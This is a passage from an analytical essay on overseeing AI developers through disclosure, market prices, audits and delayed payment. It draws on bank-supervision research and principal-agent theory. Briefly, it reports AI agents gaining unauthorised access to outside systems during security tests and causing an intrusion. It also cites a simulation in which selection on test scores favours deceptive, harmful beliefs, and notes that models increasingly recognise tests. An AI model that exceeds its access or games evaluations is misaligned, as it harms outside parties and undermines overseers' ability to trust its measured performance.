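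Anthropic's filing supports the view that disclosure gives outsiders useful facts. It revealed the price cuts, the dependence on five customers and the revenue from customers who broke the rules. It also included an official account of security tests in which Anthropic's models had gained unauthorised access to real outside systems.

Disclosure rules cover what is material, meaning what an investor would care about. With quarterly revenue of $17 billion, Anthropic could pay for $50 million of damage with 0.3 per cent of one quarter's sales. Investors might care even less about damage the company didn't have to pay for. Strauss and O'Reilly accept that no disclosure regime will fix every AI risk. They also argue that market competition, rather than rogue models, creates the risks that companies need to disclose. The Hugging Face intrusion doesn't fit that division well, because the agents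 caused the damage during a test that involved no sales.

Investors may not act on risks even when developers disclose them. The risk section of Anthropic's prospectus is about 94 pages long. It describes possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Investors still ordered nearly seven times as many shares as were available. They may have thought the risks were small, or that they would face them whichever developer they invested in. A warning about AI in general gives investors no reason to prefer one developer to another. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down the danger and calls such filings mostly repetitious boilerplate.

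A duty to report incidents could also discourage companies from looking for them. OpenAI traced the intrusion to its own agents, but a company that expected a report to lower its share price might investigate less thoroughly. Outside auditors would reduce this problem if they could run their own checks instead of relying on what the company chose to record.

Shareholders who do object may have little power. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), its co-founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and a trust with no financial stake can choose a majority of the board. Other shareholders can sell, which makes it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money, but they can't outvote the founders. This arrangement would protect managers equally whether they gave up profit to make their models safer or ignored investors' concerns about safety.

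## What happens when supervisors and managers act on the signal

Even an accurate performance signal can become less reliable once someone uses it to decide which AI systems to keep. Developers and managers then benefit from raising the measured performance, whether or not the system improves. Investors also start to guess what the supervisor will do, and trading on those guesses moves the price the supervisor is watching.

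### Paying for the part that someone can count

A bonus makes people work harder, but it also changes what they work on. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies jobs with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

Suppose a shift manager divides her week between getting orders out and maintaining the robots, and the warehouse's owner can count only the orders. On a fixed wage, she spends 20 hours on each task. An extra hour is worth $20 to the owner if she spends it on orders and $30 if she spends it on maintenance. Because she gets tired, she cuts maintenance by 48 minutes for every extra hour she spends on orders. If a bonus persuades her to spend ten more hours on orders, the owner's order count will reflect the $200 he gains from orders but not the $240 he loses from neglected robots. He is $40 worse off even before paying the bonus.

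When the employer can't measure the second task at all, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula for the best bonus per unit of measured work is

(*B*<sub>1</sub> − *dB*<sub>2</sub>) / (1 + *rσ*²*k*).

*B*<sub>1</sub> is the value to the employer of a little more measured work, *B*<sub>2</sub> is the value of a little more unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work the worker drops for each extra unit of measured work. The denominator allows for risk and grows with the worker's dislike of risk (*r*), the variance of the measurement error (*σ*²) and how quickly extra effort becomes a burden (*k*).

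In the example, the numerator is 20 − 0.8 × 30 = −4. A negative bonus would only encourage the manager to hide finished orders, so the owner should pay a fixed wage. A perfect count of orders wouldn't change this, because measurement error affects only the denominator. If maintenance were worth $10 an hour, the best bonus with a perfect count would be $12, still below the $20 that an hour of order work brings in.

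Holmstrom and Milgrom think this explains why contracts for home renovations rarely reward builders for finishing on time. Such rewards are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality. They also mention a teacher in South Carolina who was caught in 1989 giving her pupils the answers to state tests to improve her performance rating.

Buyers who pay for machines according to the profit they generate offer developers a strong bonus for one task. This gives developers a reason to cut anything that uses capacity without raising this year's profit, such as checks for worn parts. A fixed wage is a weaker remedy here than it is for people, because most people do some careful work without a bonus, while software trained only to pick more orders per hour may not.

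Selection can have the same effect even if nobody is trying to raise a score. In *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, Eicher (2026) simulated AI models that each held a set of beliefs, with a test score and a true value for every belief. Models with higher scores left more copies. When scores and values were unrelated, about 35 per cent of the surviving beliefs were deceptive, meaning that they scored well but did harm, compared with none when the two matched perfectly. As in Lo and Zhao's model, the outcome depended on how accurately people could evaluate the machines.

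In another version, 10 per cent of the initial beliefs came from a deceptive group, but 32 per cent of the final beliefs were deceptive. Eicher counts any harmful belief that scores well as deceptive, whichever group it came from, which may explain some of the rise. The percentages themselves mean little because the beliefs are random numbers rather than traits of real models.

### When output grows faster than checking

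Overseers could avoid these distortions by checking the work itself, but Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that this will become harder. In their theory, computing power and accumulated knowledge keep reducing the cost of automating a task, while the cost of verifying the result depends on human time and experience. The gap between what machines can do and what people can afford to check therefore widens. They point out that the first popular AI products produced output people could check in seconds, such as chat replies, images and short pieces of code.

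A firm may still find it profitable to use unchecked work, because it keeps the gains and shares the risk with everyone else. Measured output then rises even if much of it satisfies the measure without doing what anyone wanted. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior jobs leaves fewer people who will later have the experience to check the work.

The software company that He and colleagues studied offers a partial test. Pull requests per developer roughly doubled, and the share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent. If those shares apply to the start and end of the same period, about six times as many changes went into the product without human review, but people also reviewed over 50 per cent more changes, so their capacity to check was not fixed.

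Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence when the systems share blind spots. If two checkers each miss 10 per cent of faults independently, only 1 per cent get past both. If they miss the same faults, the second checker catches nothing extra, but a manager who sees two approvals may still feel safer.

### What bank supervisors learned from prices

Bank supervision is the best-documented case of officials using market prices to judge firms that outsiders find hard to understand. A bank's loans are difficult to value, but its bonds fall in price when investors think the bank is more likely to default. *Post-Crisis Use of Financial Market Data in Bank Supervision* (Feldman and Schmidt, 2012) lists the attractions of market prices: investors have their own money at stake, prices reflect expectations about the future, and new prices arrive every day without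 the bank or its supervisor setting them.

These prices are useful only if investors expect to bear the losses. The Minneapolis Fed's *Market Data and Bank Supervision* explains that deposit insurance and expected bailouts can distort them. Supervision may also make investors less watchful. Flannery's (1998) review of the American evidence, *Using Market Information in Prudential Bank Supervision*, observed that government oversight naturally displaces private efforts to evaluate and control banks.

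A price can inform a supervisor without influencing the bank's managers. In a set of slides, the San Francisco Fed cites a 2000 study by Bliss and Flannery, who found no strong evidence that investors influenced what managers did, though they couldn't rule it out. The slides also quote Flannery's 1998 conclusion that the evidence on whether markets or supervisors oversaw banks better was too limited to argue for relying more on either.

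Feldman and Schmidt looked back at 33 large financial firms in the 2008 financial crisis, ten of which had failed or needed a takeover. They used five kinds of market data, such as the cost of insuring a firm's debt against default. A measure triggered an alarm when it stayed above the 95th percentile of its own five-year history for two months in a row.

Seven of the ten firms set off an alarm between March 2006 and January 2007, but 16 of the 23 others had also done so by April 2007, the same 70 per cent share. A single alarm was therefore little help in telling which firms would fail. Continuous alarms were more informative for a while. Nearly all ten firms were in continuous alarm from early or mid-2007, compared with about a third of the others, but by early autumn all the others were too.

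The supervisors did worse. In a sample of 22 of these companies, they lowered one overall rating in 2007 and five in 2008. Citigroup first set off an alarm in November 2006. Its supervisors raised its rating the following spring and did not lower it below satisfactory until April 2008, five months after the company announced billions of dollars in mortgage-related losses.

These results support using prices as a warning, but they don't show that investors keep banks safe. *Understanding the Failures of Market Discipline* (Min, 2015) examines the theory that short-term creditors restrain risky banks to protect their own money. These creditors did not stop the build-up of risk before 2008, but most observers blamed outside interference rather than the theory, and policymakers relied on market discipline even more afterwards.

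Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023 even though it depended heavily on uninsured deposits, whose owners had strong reason to monitor it. In its review, the Federal Reserve (2023) blamed the bank's leaders for mismanaging basic interest rate and liquidity risks. When announcing the results, it added that its own supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's vulnerabilities and had done too little about those they found. A better signal might have revealed the vulnerabilities sooner, but it would not have made anyone act on those supervisors had already found.

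### When the price includes the repair

Feldman and Schmidt tested their alarms on years when no supervisor was using them. If investors had known that an alarm would bring a supervisor to the bank, they might have priced its bonds differently. *Market-Based Corrective Actions* (Bond, Goldstein and Prescott, 2009) shows how this can make a price useless for deciding when to act.

Suppose a sound firm is worth 100 and a badly run one is worth 70. A supervisor can raise the badly run firm's value to 100 by repairing it, but repairs are too expensive to attempt at every firm. Unlike traders, she doesn't know which firms are badly run.

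| What traders expect the supervisor to do | Price of the sound firm | Price of the badly run firm |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 70 |
| Repair the badly run firm | 100 | 100 |
| Close the badly run firm and sell its assets for 40 | 100 | 40 |

If traders expect a repair, both firms trade at 100 and the supervisor can't tell which one needs it. If she then does nothing, the badly run firm is worth only 70 and its buyers have overpaid. But if its price falls to 70, she recognises the firm and repairs it, so its sellers have accepted 70 for a firm worth 100. No price is consistent with what she will do after seeing that price. Bond and colleagues interpret this as a breakdown of trade, because dealers who quoted a price would lose money.

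Company directors who replace bad chief executives have the same difficulty. A middling share price may mean that the chief executive is mediocre, or that he is terrible and investors expect the board to dismiss him.

The supervisor can avoid the problem if her own information is accurate enough. In the model, her error must be less than half of what a repair adds, so less than 15 in this example. If her estimates are never off by more than 14, an estimate of 80 can only fit the badly run firm. If they can be off by 20, an estimate of 85 fits both firms. When her error is only just small enough, the right outcome is possible but not certain. She may still intervene too often if she watches share prices, or too rarely if she watches bond prices.

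So prices complement a supervisor's own information but can't replace it, even though traders in the model know everything about the firm. This is a problem for market-based oversight, whose appeal is that nobody has to inspect the AI system's internals.

There is some evidence that investors price in repairs. Bond and colleagues cite DeYoung and others, who found that weaker banks' bonds rose in price after an unexpectedly poor inspection. Bond and colleagues also cite studies that found only a weak link between bond prices and risk when investors expected government support.

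*Using Market Prices as a Guide for Government Intervention* (Bond and Goldstein, 2009) suggests that repairs may also discourage traders from gathering information. Suppose the badly run firm trades at 90 because few people know about its problems. A trader who knows about them could sell borrowed shares at 90 and buy them back at 70. But if her sales alert the supervisor and the repair raises the firm's value to 100, she loses 10 instead of gaining 20. She may decide not to trade, and then the supervisor learns nothing from the price.

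### Where the comparison with AI holds

The comparison is closest when an overseer repairs AI systems. Suppose a regulator used a developer's share price to decide when to look for flaws and have them fixed. Investors who expected her to succeed would have little reason to sell, so the price would stay high and she would never start looking.

The problem is weaker when the overseer removes a bad machine from use. Removal usually costs the developer money, as closure does in the last row of the table. Expected removal therefore lowers the worse firm's price further, and the prices still rank the two firms correctly. Bond and colleagues prove that when intervention lowers the value of the security, as a forced sale of a bank's assets does, the supervisor can learn everything from the price, however poor her own information is. Market-based oversight that works by removing machines therefore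 avoids this problem.

Banks are an easier case in other respects. A bank's bondholders lose money when it can't pay its debts, which is close to what its supervisor is trying to prevent, whereas harm to outsiders lowers an AI developer's share price only if investors expect the developer to pay for it. Large banks have had traded shares and bonds for decades, while few AI developers are listed and individual machines have no traded price. Bank examiners can also read and understand a loan file, but an inspector can't understand an AI system by reading its parameters, so she would have to rely on tests of its behaviour to get the independent information that the model requires.

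### Using several measures

Anyone trying to deceive an overseer has to falsify more figures if the overseer watches more of them. In Bond and colleagues' model, seeing bond prices as well as share prices stops a supervisor from intervening too often or too rarely, provided her own information is already fairly good. If it is poor, the second price doesn't help. Feldman and Schmidt consider the feedback problem secondary because supervisors already look at many markets, but this seems to understate the problem when those supervisors know little about the firm.

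More measures also bring more false alarms. If 30 unrelated measures each give a false alarm 1 per cent of the time, at least one of them will do so 26 per cent of the time. Overseers can respond more mildly to each alarm. This also makes manipulation less rewarding, but it weakens their response to real problems.

Bond and colleagues propose also trading a contract that pays 1 if the supervisor intervenes and nothing if she doesn't. This could work even if she is poorly informed. In the example, both firms' shares trade at 100, but the contract trades near 1 for the badly run firm and near 0 for the sound one. The proposal is supported by a proof that assumes traders know the firm's true condition and everyone can verify whether the supervisor intervened. The contract also gives its holders a reason to provoke an intervention.

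Changing the tests over time is another option. In Eicher's simulations, deception fell significantly only when evaluators improved, tests adapted and models could acquire new beliefs. Changing the tests requires continual spending and makes this year's scores harder to compare with last year's.

An alternative based on Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory is to give one worker the tasks that are easiest to measure and another worker the rest. The warehouse could pay one developer by the number of orders picked and another a flat fee to look after the robots. A strong bonus for orders would then no longer take time away from maintenance. The owner would have to pay two developers, though, and the first could still wear out the robots by running them too hard.

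### Random audits

An auditor who can't check everything can check a random sample. If 1 per cent of a machine's results are faulty, 299 random checks give her a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one fault. This is true whether the machine produced a hundred thousand results or a hundred million, so the cost of checking need not grow with output, as Catalini and colleagues fear it will.

At $50 a check, the audit costs about $15,000, so sampling is a good way to find common faults. It is a poor way to find rare disasters, because if only one result in 100,000 is faulty, she needs about 300,000 checks, which cost $15 million.

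Audits can also deter cheating. If auditors check 5 per cent of results and a developer gains $100 from each one it fakes, the penalty for each fake they find must exceed $2,000 to make faking unprofitable. This calculation assumes that auditors can recognise a fault and that the AI system can't tell which results they will check. Eicher notes that language models are getting better at recognising tests. Auditors can reduce that problem by sampling ordinary work after the system has finished it.

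### Delayed rewards

A buyer can also hold back part of the payment until hidden damage has had time to appear. Suppose the warehouse holds back $10,000 of each month's $40,000 rent for a year. After the first year, the developer always has $120,000 at stake. If the developer could earn 8 per cent a year on that money elsewhere, the delay costs it $800 a month, or 2 per cent of the rent, which it will probably add to the price.

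The nearest evidence comes from fast-food restaurants. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that franchise holders kept at least 90 per cent of sales after royalties, while managers of similar chain-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus. They argue that a franchise holder also owns the restaurant's future value, so a strong reward for today's sales doesn't tempt her to neglect it. The pattern fits their theory, but other differences between franchise holders and employees could also explain it.

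Delaying payment works better for stable equipment than for AI software. After a year, the developer may have replaced the software several times, and the two sides could argue about which version caused the damage. Holding back money also doesn't help the owner discover harm to people who never complain to him.

### Inspection beside prices

The best evidence supports using inspections and prices together. Krainer and Lopez, in *Using Securities Market Information for Bank Supervisory Monitoring*, found that share returns and bond yields improved a model of the ratings American inspectors gave banks. Bond prices added more for banks close to default and share prices for healthier ones. *Can the stock market tell bank supervisors anything they don't already know?* reports that default risk calculated from share prices helped predict ratings even after controlling for the banks' quarterly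 accounts.

Both studies measure how well prices predict the inspectors' opinions, which were often wrong before 2008. Krainer and Lopez's result also comes from testing the model on the data used to fit it, which is easier than forecasting. Still, the San Francisco Fed concluded that neither supervisory information nor market prices were enough alone, and that supervisors should add prices to what they already knew.

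Inspection is expensive and requires the work that market-based oversight was supposed to save. It also depends on access. Bond and colleagues show that a supervisor with fairly good information can use prices better if she publishes what she knows, but a bank that expects publication may show her less. Bond and Goldstein conclude in the published version of the work, *Government Intervention and Information Aggregation by Prices*, that a government should limit its transparency in some respects.

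Someone also has to decide what happens after an alarm. Feldman and Schmidt examined a Federal Reserve proposal that required only a report on the bank's condition within 30 days, and they opposed automatic penalties because prices are noisy. This approach leaves room for the inaction that the Federal Reserve found at Silicon Valley Bank. A rule that closed a bank or withdrew an AI system when a price fell to a set level would remove that discretion, but a rival could trigger it by pushing the price down, even at a loss.
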